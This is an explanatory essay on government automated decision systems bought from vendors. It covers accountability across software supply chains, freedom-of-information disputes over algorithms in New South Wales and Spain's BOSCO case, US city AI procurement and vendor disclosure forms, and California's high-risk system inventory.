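# Government automated decisions made with bought software: transparency, human review and the powers of regulators

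## How a government decision comes to depend on bought software

Automated decision-making is the use of software to make a decision about a person, or to produce a score, flag or recommendation that an official then uses. Governments use it to set benefit payments, raise debts against people, sort visa applications and pick people for enforcement. The public body legally responsible for the decision (the agency) often buys the software from a company (the vendor), and the vendor's product usually needs code, data, models or hosting from other companies. These companies form a software supply chain. The decision logic (the rules, weights or model that turn a person's data into an output) is somewhere in that chain.

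An agency that bought its software may have to ask the vendor why it refused someone, and the vendor may have to ask somebody else, whereas an agency that wrote its own program can, at least in principle, look up the reason. The official who is supposed to check the result has the same difficulty, as does a court or commissioner later reviewing whether it was right.

### Rules, scores and summaries

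The oldest automated systems apply fixed rules. A program works out a payment from a formula in an Act of Parliament, and anyone with the formula and the claimant's figures can redo the sum by hand. In machine learning, a developer runs a program over thousands of past cases whose outcomes are known, and the program adjusts numerical weights until its outputs match those outcomes reasonably well. It then gives each new person a score, say 63 out of 100, although nobody wrote down a rule that leads to 63. Large language models, which learn from huge quantities of text, can reduce a sixty-page medical file to one page. The summary contains no decision, but an official who reads only the summary cannot consider anything it leaves out.

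The *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026) from Australia's Office of Parliamentary Counsel, written for officials who commission federal bills, lists five uses of automated systems: making a decision, recommending one, supplying commentary on law or policy, producing a summary or preliminary assessment, and finding facts, for example by matching databases. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision Making Better Practice Guide* (2025) has nearly the same list.

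Whether software makes a decision or only recommends one has legal consequences. According to the Office of Parliamentary Counsel, a system that makes decisions under legislation needs express authority in the statute. The statute must also identify, by position or title, the person whom the law will treat as the decision-maker, usually the minister or the head of the department. That person can therefore be the legal decision-maker for a refusal without having seen the file. The Office's note does not set these requirements for software that recommends or summarises, which gives an agency some reason to keep an official at the end of the process, however little that official does.

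It also matters whether the question calls for judgement. Deciding whether someone "has made reasonable efforts" takes judgement, while checking a claimant's age does not. Lawyers call it fettering a discretion when an agency applies preset criteria to a matter that the law requires an official to weigh case by case, and a program can do this on a very large scale. Australian courts have not settled whether an official must exercise every discretion personally. The Commonwealth Ombudsman tells agencies to get independent legal advice before automating a discretion.

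In human review, a person examines the software's output before or after it takes effect. The review is meaningful only if that person has the information, competence, time and authority to change the result. An override is a reviewer's decision to depart from the output. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a computer's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong, makes overrides less likely, and the size of this effect has to be measured in experiments.

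In December 2025 Guardian Australia reported, from an internal staff briefing, that from mid-2026 a computer program would generate funding plans for participants in Australia's disability insurance scheme, and that staff would have no discretion to amend them. The National Disability Insurance Agency (NDIA), which runs the scheme, promised in *a new way of planning* that trained staff would always approve the plans. Both statements can be true, because a person can approve a plan without having the power to change it. The agency also took its starting point for assessing people's needs from an outside tool, the Centre for Disability Studies' I-CAN v6, according to NDIA's *New tool to deliver simpler pathway to disability supports*.

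### One claim, followed through the chain

Take an invented claimant, Joan Pryce, a 54-year-old warehouse worker with a damaged spine, who applies for a disability benefit.

Under the statute, the benefit goes to anyone whose condition makes them unlikely to return to work within two years. The agency's policy staff turn that test into business rules that a computer can apply. Under their manual, caseworkers must refuse a claim when the "return-to-work score" is 60 or more, unless they record a reason not to. This rule is already hard to reconcile with the Commonwealth Ombudsman's advice that each business rule should follow the structure of the Act and cite the section it came from, because no section of the statute mentions a score.

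An integrator, a company that combines several suppliers' products into one system, built the case system. The system takes in Joan's form, checks her age and residence, requests all other information from outside and shows the results on the caseworker's screen. The integrator keeps the source code, the human-readable text of the program, which a reader could use to check the decision logic. Publishing the manual would not show whether the code follows it. A programmer who typed "more than 60" instead of "60 or more" would change the outcome for everyone who scores exactly 60. The Commonwealth Ombudsman considers running test cases with policy staff the most practical way to find such errors.

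The score comes from a model that a vendor trained on old claims. The agency chose the threshold of 60, but the vendor controls how claims are scored. Suppose the vendor retrains the model in March and scores rise by about six points. Joan would have scored 57 in February and received the benefit, but in April she scores 63, which is above the threshold, even though her spine, the Act and the manual have not changed.

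The vendor needs medical facts in a structured form to produce the score, so it sends Joan's sixty pages to a language model that a different company runs. The model returns a list of her physical limits, which the vendor uses in the score, and a one-page summary, which goes to the caseworker. If both leave out a surgeon's remark that Joan cannot sit for more than twenty minutes, the caseworker will be checking the score against a summary that is missing the same fact.

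A data supplier adds Joan Pryce's work history, including a job that a different Joan Pryce held last autumn. Most of this runs on computers rented from a cloud host.

| Link | Who knows the decision logic | Who can change it | What the caseworker sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Anyone who reads it | Parliament | The text |
| Policy rules | Agency policy staff, and the public if the agency publishes them | The agency | The manual |
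| Integrator's case system | The integrator's programmers | The integrator, usually when the agency asks and pays | Forms and fields |
| Vendor's score | The vendor | The vendor | "63: refuse" |
| Language model | The AI company, though even its engineers cannot fully explain a given summary | The AI company; the vendor can reword its instructions to the model | One page of text |
| Data supplier | The supplier, which knows how it matches names to records | The supplier | A line of work history |
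| Cloud host | Nobody there needs to | The host cannot rewrite the rules, but it can change or withdraw the service | Nothing |

The caseworker could discover the wrong job by phoning Joan and find the surgeon's remark by spending an hour with the full file. But nothing on the screen or in the file records the March retraining, so the caseworker could not discover it in these ways.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman warns that an agency that hires an outside provider keeps its legal duties and must also manage the contract. Brown (2023), in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, points out that public bodies often cannot meet their legal duties without information from suppliers further up the chain, and that they also need a way to report problems to whoever can fix them. Brown separates systems that an organisation builds in-house, systems that call on another company's model, and systems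 that a developer builds for a customer. Joan's claim involves both of the last two. Building in-house would shorten the supply chain but not eliminate it. One analysis that Brown cites found that TensorFlow, a widely used machine-learning toolkit, depended on 97 Python modules.

### Why nobody can see the whole chain

*Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) explains in general terms what has gone wrong for Joan. It defines accountability as a procedure in which an actor explains its conduct to a forum, such as a regulator, which weighs the explanation and may impose consequences. When many people have contributed to an outcome, it is hard to find the right actor and to hold any one of them responsible. This is known as the problem of many hands. Helen Nissenbaum applied it to computing in 1996, when a vendor would typically assemble components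 into a finished product and ship it.

Cloud services have made the problem worse, in their view. A company now tends to keep its component on its own servers and sell access to it, so it retains control after the sale. This let Joan's vendor retrain its software in March without anyone at the agency installing anything. Cloud providers can disclaim liability, as vendors once did for software they had handed over, and can also reserve the right to change or withdraw the service.

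Data flows connect these companies, and the route can differ from case to case. In an example from Cobbe and colleagues, a service that detects a face in a video may pass the image to a different service to identify the person, and the identity may trigger a third system. Similarly, a benefit claim with handwritten records might pass through a text-recognition company that Joan's typed file never reaches. The full chain may become clear only after it has produced its result. If a service is biased, the products that depend on it inherit the bias, and their makers may notice only that something looks odd, without being able to tell where the problem began.

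Cobbe and colleagues' most useful idea is the "accountability horizon", the point beyond which an actor cannot see. A company generally knows whom it deals with directly and perhaps whom those firms deal with. Joan's agency does not know how anyone tested the language model, and the company behind the model does not know that the model's summaries are used in decisions to refuse benefits. An impact assessment, a documented evaluation of a system's risks made before its use, needs both kinds of knowledge, and often no single organisation has both. Cobbe and colleagues call risk management "arguably not appropriate in this context", although much of the new law on AI relies on it.

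They find a similar misfit in European data protection law. The law places most duties on the "controller", the party in actual control of the processing, and far fewer on a "processor" that follows the controller's instructions. An organisation that buys an AI service will probably count as the controller, even if it accepted the provider's standard terms and has no access to the model. The EU's Court of Justice looks at the facts as well as the contract, but only after someone brings a case or opens an investigation.

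In June 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, was asked about a US missile strike on a school in Iran. US forces were using Palantir's targeting system, which included Anthropic's model Claude. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used* (2026), Amodei said that "a human makes the final decision" and thought the principle had held, but did not know what part, if any, Claude had played. The Next Web found the two statements hard to reconcile, because a supplier that cannot see how a customer used its model has no way to confirm that a human made the final decision.

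Cobbe and colleagues explain well why a full description of one component reveals so little about the whole system, and why even a cooperative vendor may be unable to answer questions about it. But they collected no new data, so they cannot show how common or severe the problem is, and they do not test their generalisation that the horizon is one or two steps. Their examples come mainly from commerce, such as exam-monitoring software that repackages Amazon's face recognition. They also say that standard-form contracts are the rule "at least for smaller clients". A national benefits agency is a large client and could insist on test results, or on notice before the vendor retrains a model. Whether agencies do so depends on how they buy. Cobbe and colleagues mention tracing data between companies and making AI providers find out what their customers want the service for, but say they have no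 concrete measures to propose.

### Who can ask questions, and what they can demand

Several public bodies could examine Joan's refusal. A privacy commissioner, called a data protection authority in the EU, is an independent official who supervises how organisations handle personal information. This office would deal with the matter of the other Joan Pryce's job. An information commissioner oversees freedom of information law, which lets the public request government records. This commissioner could consider whether the agency may withhold its manual or its contract with the vendor. In Australia and the United Kingdom, one office has both roles. An ombudsman investigates complaints of unfair or unlawful administration. In the state of New South Wales, these include complaints that an agency designed or used an automated system improperly, according to the NSW Ombudsman's *Automated decision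 making systems*. Public auditors examine how agencies spend money and run programmes, so they would look at the scoring contract rather than Joan's case. Courts decide whether the refusal was lawful.

All of these bodies except the courts spend much of their time advising. For example, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner's *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act* recommends that agencies publish a list of the decisions they automate and state the type of system, "from simple calculators to machine learning". This would be close to an algorithm register, a public list of the automated systems that government bodies use. An agency can disregard advice, though publicity makes this harder. An ombudsman can take a concern to parliament, as the NSW Ombudsman did in its special report *The new machinery of government* (2021).

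A power to compel documents goes further. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes records *about* a system (how it was commissioned, built and tested) from records *from* a system (logs of what it did). To explain Joan's refusal, an investigator would need both the log entry showing 63 and the vendor's papers on the March retraining. EU law requires organisations to keep both kinds of record for certain systems and gives authorities some access to them. But good records are not guaranteed. Chappidi and colleagues surveyed 100 practitioners and found that record-keeping was widespread, but that internal and external demands conflicted and some employees resisted the practices.

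In response to a demand for information, the agency can also provide only what it has or can get under its contract. It has the manual, the threshold and Joan's file. The vendor holds the model's weights and can claim commercial confidentiality to protect its trade secrets and business information. Members of the public who use freedom of information law will often face that objection, but an investigator with statutory powers may be able to read the documents in private.

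Ombudsmen and auditors can often demand documents but only recommend action. Courts and some regulators can issue orders. Brown gives the example of Italy's data protection authority, which temporarily barred the American developer of the chatbot Replika from processing Italian users' data. That order applied directly to the company that controlled the software. A court that finds the refusal of Joan's claim unlawful will more often deal only with the agency, setting the decision aside and telling it to decide again. If the agency then runs her claim through the same system, it will get the same score of 63.

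## Two requests for the code behind a benefit: New South Wales and Spain

Freedom of information law covers records that an agency holds, so a request for the code behind a decision can fail when the agency bought the software and the vendor keeps the code. A social housing tenant in New South Wales had this problem when she asked how a program had calculated her rent subsidy. A tribunal ruled against her in 2022. In Spain, the group Civio asked for the source code of a program that decides who gets a discount on electricity bills. A transparency council and two courts rejected the request, but the country's supreme court ordered the code's disclosure in September 2025.

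### The tenant's request

The tenant wanted to know how the state's housing department had calculated her subsidy and how she could verify the figure. According to the Information and Privacy Commission NSW's *Case Summary on Automated decision making and access to information*, a private contractor, Northgate Public Services, created and operated the software. The tenant applied to the department under the Government Information (Public Access) Act 2009, the state's freedom of information law. The department gave her some information but said it did not hold the algorithm (the method of calculation), the software specification (the description of what the program must do) or the source code. Northgate held all three, which remained its intellectual property.

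She asked the state's Information Commissioner to review two of the department's decisions, and the commissioner recommended that the department decide again. By May 2020 the dispute was before the NSW Civil and Administrative Tribunal, where the commissioner exercised her right to appear, which she generally reserves for novel, complex or significant cases. The tribunal upheld the refusal in *O'Brien v Secretary, Department Communities and Justice*, a title that uses the department's newer name.

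### Which vendor records the public can reach

The Act gives people an enforceable right to information in records that an agency holds, unless there is an overriding public interest against disclosure. A record in a private company's hands counts as held by the agency if the agency has an immediate right of access to it. Section 121 is meant to create such rights. It obliges agencies to write them into any contract under which a private company provides services to the public on the agency's behalf. As the Information and Privacy Commission NSW sets out, the clause must cover three kinds of information in the company's records:

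- information that relates directly to how the company performs the services;
- information that the company collected from the members of the public to whom it provides or offers them;
- information that the company received from the agency so that it could provide them.

Northgate's algorithm would fit most naturally under performance of the services. The tenant's income details would count as information received from the agency if the department passed them on.

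The clause need not cover information that would tend to reveal the company's financing, financial modelling, costs or profit margins, or information that an Act forbids the company to give the agency. It also need not cover information that, if the agency saw it, could reasonably be expected to put the company at a "substantial commercial disadvantage in relation to the agency", now or in the future.

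Section 121 requires agencies to include the clause, but the public's right to the vendor's records depends on the contract containing it. If an agency leaves it out, the agency has no immediate right to those records and the law does not treat it as holding them. The department then tells an applicant, who had no part in the contract, that it does not have the information. That answer is legally correct even if the department broke the law by omitting the clause.

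It is also unclear how many software contracts the section covers. Arguably, Northgate provided calculations to the department and only the department provided anything to the public. The commission calls the definition of a service a significant issue for contracts about machine-assisted decisions. It cites *IW v City of Perth*, a 1997 case about Western Australia's discrimination law. The judges in that case gave "services" a wide meaning, but thought it could not include a refusal to use a planning discretion in an applicant's favour. A vendor whose software helps officials exercise a statutory discretion might argue on the same reasoning that it provides no service to the public.

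It is even harder to get information from companies further along the supply chain, because the section applies to contracts between an agency and a private company. In the invented case of Joan Pryce, the language model company dealt only with the vendor. A clause in the agency's contract would cover the vendor's records about the model, which might contain very little.

### Would the department still have needed Northgate?

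Two published accounts give different reasons for the tribunal's refusal. In *Information Commissioner's Update* (2022), a talk to information access practitioners, the commissioner, Elizabeth Tydd, stresses that the department's contract predated section 121. Without a contractual requirement, the department had no immediate right of access. *NSW Government Bulletin* (2022), from the Australian law firm Holding Redlich, instead reports a finding that Northgate would face a substantial commercial disadvantage, because the department might no longer need its services if it had the algorithm.

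The tribunal may well have relied on both grounds. The official catchwords, which the legal news site Mondaq reprinted, list the older contract, the meaning of providing services and copyright among the issues. The difference matters for later applicants. If the contract's age was decisive, the problem will shrink as old contracts expire. But if the commercial ground is enough by itself, an agency could sign a new contract, comply fully with section 121 and still have no right to see the algorithm.

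The commercial ground follows the statute's wording. The exception concerns disadvantage "in relation to the agency", so it protects a vendor's position against its own customer, and the vendor most clearly loses that position when the customer can do without it. The prediction about what the department would do is less convincing. If Northgate's algorithm only applied the department's own subsidy rules, the department could already give those rules to another developer, and would have gained little from seeing Northgate's version. If the algorithm did more than that, Northgate was deciding part of what tenants paid, which is a strong reason for somebody outside the company to examine it.

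In either case the department would still have needed someone to run the program, maintain it and connect it to the housing records. Copyright would still have protected the code after officials had read it, so they could not simply have run a copy. The risk to Northgate also depended on which document was disclosed. Source code could save a rival developer months of work, a specification rather less, and the arithmetic behind one tenant's subsidy almost none.

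Under this reasoning, the more an agency depends on a vendor's secret method, the more the vendor loses by revealing it and the stronger its claim to the exception. Holding Redlich points out that the decision does not stop agencies from securing the contractual access that section 121 describes, and that each claim of disadvantage needs its own assessment. An agency's contract could require the vendor to provide the specification and a full calculation for each tenant, but not the source code.

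In the later case of *Ireland v Central Coast Council*, the tribunal confirmed that the Act's definition of a record may include algorithms, software specifications and source code, according to the Information and Privacy Commission NSW's *Information access case notes*. An agency that says it does not hold them must give evidence. Agencies can therefore no longer refuse a request on the ground that code is not a record, though this does not help an applicant when the vendor has the only copy. The commission has published a template access clause and urges agencies to settle who will hold the information, in what form, and how people will get access to it when they enter into a contract.

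### BOSCO and the electricity discount

Spain's *bono social* takes 35 per cent off the energy charge in the regulated electricity tariff for "vulnerable" consumers and 50 per cent for "severely vulnerable" ones. People can qualify by income, and the threshold depends on household size and on circumstances such as disability. Large families, pensioners on the minimum retirement or disability pension and recipients of the state's minimum income benefit qualify whatever they earn. Since November 2017 a government program called BOSCO has applied these fixed rules.

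The Tribunal Supremo's *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025), the judgment of Spain's supreme court, describes the procedure. A consumer applies to an electricity retailer, which enters the details into BOSCO. The screen then shows that the consumer meets the requirements, does not meet them, or could not be checked. BOSCO gives no reasons for a refusal, partly to keep the household's private data from the retailer. The retailer must follow the result and pass it on. No official looks at the case first, and the retailer's employee has neither the information nor the authority to correct a mistake. A consumer who disagrees can complain to the consumer protection services, but without knowing which requirement BOSCO found unmet. In November 2024 Spain's data protection authority classified BOSCO's output as an automated decision under EU law, and rejected the view that the program was only a lookup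 tool.

Civio is a non-profit foundation that monitors public institutions. It said that BOSCO was wrongly denying the discount to widows and asking large families for a consent that the regulations did not require. Civio wanted to check the code for other errors. No court ruled that the two errors it reported existed.

### Seven years of refusals

In September 2018 Civio asked the energy ministry for BOSCO's technical specification, test results, source code and any other document explaining how it worked. The ministry did not reply, which Spanish law treats as a refusal, and Civio complained to the Council of Transparency and Good Governance.

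The ministry then argued that source code was not public information, that disclosure would endanger national and public security, and that others could copy a program which the state had developed and owned. It also said that it could not release the program in part. In February 2019 the Council dismissed the security claims, because the ministry had offered almost no argument for them, but accepted that intellectual property protected the source code. It ordered the ministry to hand over everything else. Civio received a functional analysis describing what BOSCO did and how, and a set of test cases listing the situations an applicant might be in and BOSCO's response to each.

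Civio went to court for the code itself, and a central administrative court rejected the claim in December 2021. The judge thought that the two documents already showed how BOSCO worked and that it worked correctly. In the judge's view, a public body granted the discount and BOSCO was a tool used at one stage, so a refused applicant could challenge the decision under the regulations without seeing the code. The judge also said that when BOSCO could not make the check, the applicant was asked for more documents. But the ministerial order quoted in the 2025 judgment requires the retailer to reject the application and pass on the reason that BOSCO gives.

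The security case was more detailed by this time. The head of the IT unit that ran BOSCO warned that attackers could study the code for "zero-day" flaws, which are weaknesses still unknown to those responsible for the system and for which no patch exists. Staff would have trouble noticing such an attack. An intruder might get from BOSCO to tax and social security databases, or to records showing that an applicant had a disability or was a victim of gender violence. Spain's National Cryptologic Centre added that revealing source code makes any program's vulnerabilities more severe.

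The Audiencia Nacional, a national appeal court, agreed in April 2024. It considered intellectual property a sufficient reason on its own and also accepted the security risks as a reason.

### How the supreme court weighed the objections

The Tribunal Supremo accepted much of the government's case. Civio had argued that BOSCO was a regulation written in computer language, and regulations have no copyright in Spain. The judges disagreed and treated BOSCO as a copyrighted program, a status Civio itself had accepted at the hearing. They also could not reopen the factual finding that releasing the code carried some risk.

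Spain's Supreme Court reached a different result because of how the country's transparency law treats exceptions. Article 14 lists interests that can limit access, including public security and intellectual property. Any limit must be justified and proportionate, and the agency must consider whether a superior public or private interest favours access. The Audiencia Nacional had identified the risks of disclosure but had not weighed them against the interests in favour of it.

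According to the judges, copyright lets authors recover their investment and encourages them to create more. These aims matter little when the state writes a program because the law requires one, uses it for public functions and is not competing in a market. The government could limit unauthorised copying by attaching conditions to access, such as a duty of confidentiality or a signed promise to use the code only to check it.

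The Cryptologic Centre's evidence was too general. If a refusal could be justified because disclosure makes the flaws of *any* program more severe, nobody could ever obtain source code under the transparency law. The judges noted that the code contained no applicants' personal data, and that outside readers can find weaknesses that a program's own developers missed. They pointed to Radar COVID, the contact-tracing app whose code the Spanish government published. That comparison is imperfect, since developers who expect to publish their code can prepare for it, and BOSCO's developers may not have done so. But Civio was asking for access for itself, and a confidentiality duty would reduce the security risk as well as the risk of copying.

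The judges weighed this against the interests of the people who depend on the discount, many of whom are poor. BOSCO gives them no reasons for its decisions, and an error in an automatic program affects everyone in the same position. No independent authority was checking such programs. A functional description was not enough, because it could not establish that the code matched the regulations. The court annulled the Council's decision and ordered the state to give Civio the source code. By then the Council had changed its own view on access to algorithms and withdrawn from the case.

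| Decision | Intellectual property | Security | Source code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency Council, February 2019 | Prevents disclosure | Not properly argued | Refused |
| Central administrative court, December 2021 | Prevents disclosure | Prevents disclosure | Refused |
| Audiencia Nacional, April 2024 | Prevents disclosure, sufficient alone | Prevents disclosure | Refused |
| Supreme court, September 2025 | Applies, but public interest outweighs it | Real risk, but public interest outweighs it | Granted |

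When Civio filed its appeal, it asked in *Transparency of public-sector algorithms at stake* (2025) whether a government can refuse to disclose how programs that decide on people's rights work. After the judgment, Civio (2025) called the ruling precedent-setting and "a giant step towards algorithmic transparency". The court was more cautious, saying that transparency about automated decisions may sometimes require access to source code, and that Civio has a right to BOSCO's. The judgment does not order the ministry to publish the code, and other agencies can still argue that their programs are different.

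The ministry was also slow to comply. In its management report for 2025, Civio wrote that it still did not have the source code at the end of the year.

### Why the two requests ended differently

Comparing the Spanish decisions helps to separate the causes. The state owned BOSCO throughout and all four bodies applied the same article, yet three of them kept the code secret. So state ownership and a flexible statute were not enough to secure its release. Civio won because the last court took a different view of the public interest and insisted on weighing it.

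A similar change of view would have done little for the tenant in New South Wales. The Act there also has a public interest test that favours disclosure, but it applies only to information that an agency holds. The tribunal had found that the department had no right to Northgate's records, so the test did not apply to them. Under the exception for commercial disadvantage, too, an agency need not obtain the information if the disadvantage is substantial, however badly a tenant needs it.

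For the tenant, the vendor's possession of the code mattered most. If the department had written its own subsidy calculator, it would have held the code, and on the reasoning in *Ireland* the code could have counted as a record. To refuse her request, the department would then have had to show an overriding public interest against disclosure. Copyright might have affected the form of access. In *Webb v Port Stephens Council*, another case in the Information and Privacy Commission NSW notes, the tribunal approved view-only access where providing the information would have breached copyright. The tenant, or a programmer helping her, might have had to read the code in an office, but that would still have been far more access than she got.

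If a vendor had built BOSCO, Spanish law would still cover any code delivered to the ministry, because the law applies to information that a public body possesses and has either produced or acquired. But the weighing would be much harder for Civio. The vendor would have a real investment to recover, and article 14 also lists economic and commercial interests as a possible ground for refusal. The argument that copyright counts for less in state-made software would no longer apply. If the vendor had kept the code on its own servers, the ministry might not have possessed it, and Civio could have received the same answer as the tenant.

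The Spanish ruling is therefore weaker authority for bought software than its language about democracy and transparency suggests. It still gives governments a practical reason to acquire the code when they sign the contract, or at least a copy and the right to show it to others, though vendors will usually charge for this.

### What the code leaves out

Even a complete copy of the code may not explain a particular decision. In an invented example, a tenant pays a quarter of her household income towards a weekly rent of $400, and a subsidy covers the rest. She earns $800 a week, so she should pay $200 and receive $200, but her letter gives the subsidy as $180. Someone may have typed her income as $880, in which case her share is $220 and the program has calculated correctly from a wrong figure. Or the program may be adding her child's $80 disability allowance to her income, contrary to the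 policy, which would also produce a subsidy of $180.

The source code would reveal the mistake about the allowance but not the typing error, because her income is not in the code. A statement listing the inputs and each step of the calculation would reveal both, and she could check it without a programmer. It would also disclose less of the vendor's work. EU data protection law separately gives the person concerned a right to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision. That right has its own treatment of trade secrets, and the Tribunal Supremo noted that it is not the same as a right to source code.

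BOSCO's results likewise depend on what the retailer enters and on what other government databases contain. If a database records a widow's pension under the wrong heading, a program that follows the regulations perfectly may still refuse her. Civio would also need the code that was in use when it made its request in 2018, because a copy of today's program might not contain an error that affected applicants seven years earlier.

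BOSCO applies fixed rules, so its source code should contain nearly all of the decision logic. The source code of a scoring system built with machine learning might show only that the program multiplies a person's data by thousands of weights, with the weights in a separate file and the past cases that produced them stored elsewhere. An applicant could therefore receive all the source code they requested and still learn very little about how the system makes decisions.

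A program's code also doesn't show how many people it has affected. If Civio finds a faulty instruction about widows, it will know that BOSCO treats certain applications wrongly. It would also have to request the records of BOSCO's results to learn how many widows lost the discount and whether the ministry owes them money.

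## How American cities and California buy and list automated systems

The tenant in New South Wales lost her case partly because of a contract that the housing department had signed years before her request. Researchers in the United States have studied how public bodies choose products and agree to contract terms. They met officials who could not get basic facts from vendors, and some who did not know what their colleagues had already acquired. California requires its state agencies to report their most consequential automated systems every year, and the agencies reported none in the first year.

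### How AI reaches a city office

*Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 19 employees of seven US cities, held between December 2023 and June 2024. Most of the employees worked in IT or innovation departments. To find interviewees, the researchers began with their own contacts and asked them for introductions to colleagues. They sorted 23 hours of recordings by theme and compared the results with the cities' purchasing handbooks and contract templates. Large cities are over-represented, and the researchers interviewed no vendors.

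Five of the seven cities could not build AI themselves. The formal way to buy it is a request for proposals: the city publishes its needs, vendors submit bids, a group of officials scores them, and the city negotiates a contract with the winner. During this process a city can ask how a vendor trained its model, or insist on access to records. But the interviewees described several ways around it:

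- **Small purchases.** Below a certain price, which varies by city, employees can pay with a government purchasing card, and the city accepts the vendor's standard terms.
- **Free services and gifts.** Employees can sign up for a free chatbot, and companies, foundations and universities donate software. Palantir gave New Orleans its predictive policing technology as a "philanthropic gift".
- **Piggyback contracts.** A city adopts a contract that another government negotiated, often without adding terms of its own.
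- **New features in old software.** A vendor adds AI to a product the city already uses. Some vendors refused to let cities opt out.

Johnson and colleagues conclude that most AI arrives by these informal routes, but their nineteen interviews cannot establish a proportion. A benefits agency is unlikely to buy a fraud-scoring system with a purchasing card. The informal routes matter more for general tools, such as a chatbot that a caseworker might use to summarise a claimant's file.

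A procurement director said that the price thresholds exist to direct scrutiny to the riskiest purchases. But price is a poor measure of risk for AI. For example, an employee in one city used a free transcription tool that could have passed residents' information to its vendor. Another interviewee believed their city had never bought any AI, but colleagues said it had. One large city avoids relying on price by sending everything that involves a vendor, even a donation, through a central review.

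In formal purchases, IT reviewers usually checked whether software was secure, easy to use and compatible with the city's other systems, and they assumed that it did what its programmers intended. A statistical model can pass all those checks and still be wrong about the city's residents. One team bought a chatbot without talking to the vendor about the risk of false answers.

When cities asked harder questions, vendors often refused to answer and cited intellectual property. They withheld model weights, training data and even accuracy figures for different demographic groups, and would not say whether they would train their models on the city's data. A privacy manager whose city got performance figures did not know what level was acceptable. Cities also had to sign a contract before they could use the product, so several employees noticed what the contract lacked only after problems appeared.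 One contract entitled the city to only five support calls.

An official's authority within the city made a large difference. In one city, the council required an AI review before any purchase, and the official in charge called off a purchase when the vendor said that basic performance information was "proprietary". Reviewers in other cities could only advise, and many purchases went ahead even though the vendor had not met the city's standards.

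### What vendors write about their own products

The GovAI Coalition, a group of state and local agencies, wrote the AI FactSheet so that each city would not have to write its own questions for vendors. The form has 23 open-ended questions, and more than 300 public bodies use it. In *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026), Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues examined the 39 completed FactSheets that the coalition had received by October 2025, including some that were not public. Two researchers independently scored the answers from 1 (little or no relevant information) to 3 (substantive), using criteria from the Center for Democracy & Technology, and settled disagreements by discussion. The team also interviewed nine people from vendors and ten officials.

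Vendors did best at explaining what their products were for, and 16 of the 39 FactSheets received the top score on this. Twenty-two received the lowest score on training data. One vendor disclosed only that it had used "tens of thousands of images". Twenty-one FactSheets contained no performance results, and 18 of those named a measure, such as accuracy, without giving a number. Others gave a number that a buyer could not interpret, such as "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". No vendor reported a test on a publicly available dataset, so an official could not compare two products. One vendor answered the performance question by citing a 70 to 90 per cent cut in the time needed to write a report, which does not show whether the reports were accurate.

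The coalition publishes many FactSheets in a searchable registry. Vendors told the researchers that they saw the form as a chance to attract customers but feared that competitors would read it. The form is written as if one company could see the whole system, but many vendors could not have answered fully because they had built their products on another company's model and did not know how that company had trained it. Cobbe and colleagues call this limit the "accountability horizon".

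The FactSheets helped officials start conversations with vendors, in which they could follow up vague answers. One interviewee said that a vendor had answered as well as it could because it knew the question "wasn't a 'gotcha'". But the forms were not enough to vet a product. Kuehnert and colleagues advise the coalition not to certify quality from FactSheets alone, and also recommend independent audits, trial runs and tests.

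The scores measure how much vendors disclosed, not whether it was accurate, so a detailed but false answer could still score 3. The study did not compare purchases made with and without a FactSheet. The researchers worked with the coalition's leaders and volunteered in the group, which might have biased them in favor of the form, but their results reflect poorly on it.

### California's empty inventory

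A FactSheet describes a product for sale, but residents also need to know which products the government uses on them. California's *Assembly Bill No. 302* (2023) ordered the state's technology department to compile an inventory of high-risk automated decision systems and report it every year.

The law defines an automated decision system as a process derived from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or artificial intelligence that issues a "simplified output", such as a score, classification or recommendation. The output must assist or replace discretionary human decisions and materially affect people. The system is high-risk if those decisions have a legal or similarly significant effect, for example on access to housing, education, employment, credit or health care, or in criminal justice.

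Because the definition includes systems that only assist a decision, an agency cannot leave a system out just because an official makes the final decision. The definition exempts calculators and databases and covers only discretionary decisions, so a fixed-rule program like Spain's BOSCO would probably not count, even if it wrongly refused many people. The law also excludes the courts, the legislature and the University of California.

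For the first inventory, the California Department of Technology emailed the IT heads of 204 agencies a form that included the definition of a high-risk system. According to the department's *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025), 198 agencies replied (197 elsewhere in the document), and none reported a high-risk system. Victoria Copeland and Stevie Glaberson, who study technology and privacy, requested the underlying data. They received one spreadsheet with a column headed "Is ADS used" and the word "no" beside each agency, as they recount in *Why California's AI transparency law for state government use was destined to fail* (2026).

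CalMatters' *State claims there's zero high-risk AI in California government* (2025) reported the state's claim alongside evidence against it. The state's employment department had used a fraud detection system that paused unemployment benefits for 600,000 people between Christmas and New Year's in 2020. The prison system had used the COMPAS tool for at least a decade, according to CalMatters reporter Khari Johnson in *California Admits Using High-Risk AI* (2026).

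Siegel Singh (2026) wrote in *“Going Back to Cali” for AI Governance Lessons* that a simple Google search would disprove the inventory's count of zero high-risk systems. Some of her examples are weak, since a chatbot for students applying for financial aid or a traffic research project might well fall outside the definition. But she also listed the Thomson Reuters fraud tool used by the employment department, and the department itself reported that tool as high-risk for the next inventory.

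Jonathan Porat, California's chief technology officer, said the state relied on agencies' reports and their interpretation of "high-risk", according to Briefly's *Facts Contradict Claims by State Government that It Uses No High-risk AI*, a summary of the CalMatters story. An agency could therefore misread the definition or overlook a system without being corrected.

### From zero to six

The California Department of Technology's latest *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026) counts six systems in use at three agencies. It also lists one in development, which uses an OpenAI model to check whether cannabis packaging might appeal to children, and one that a university campus tried and dropped. The department attributed the increase to evaluating the answers more thoroughly, including by meeting with agencies.

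| System in use | Output | What staff can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (prisons) | Levels of need, such as for drug treatment, and a suggested rehabilitation plan | Override it |
| California Static Risk Assessment (prisons) | Risk of a new felony arrest, from 1 to 5 | The prison system cannot change an automated score |
| Parole Violation and Disposition Tracking System | Suggested response to a violation; advice to keep someone on parole or discharge them | Override it and record why |
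| Proctorio (California State University) | Flags for possible cheating in exams | Consider the flags; students can appeal |
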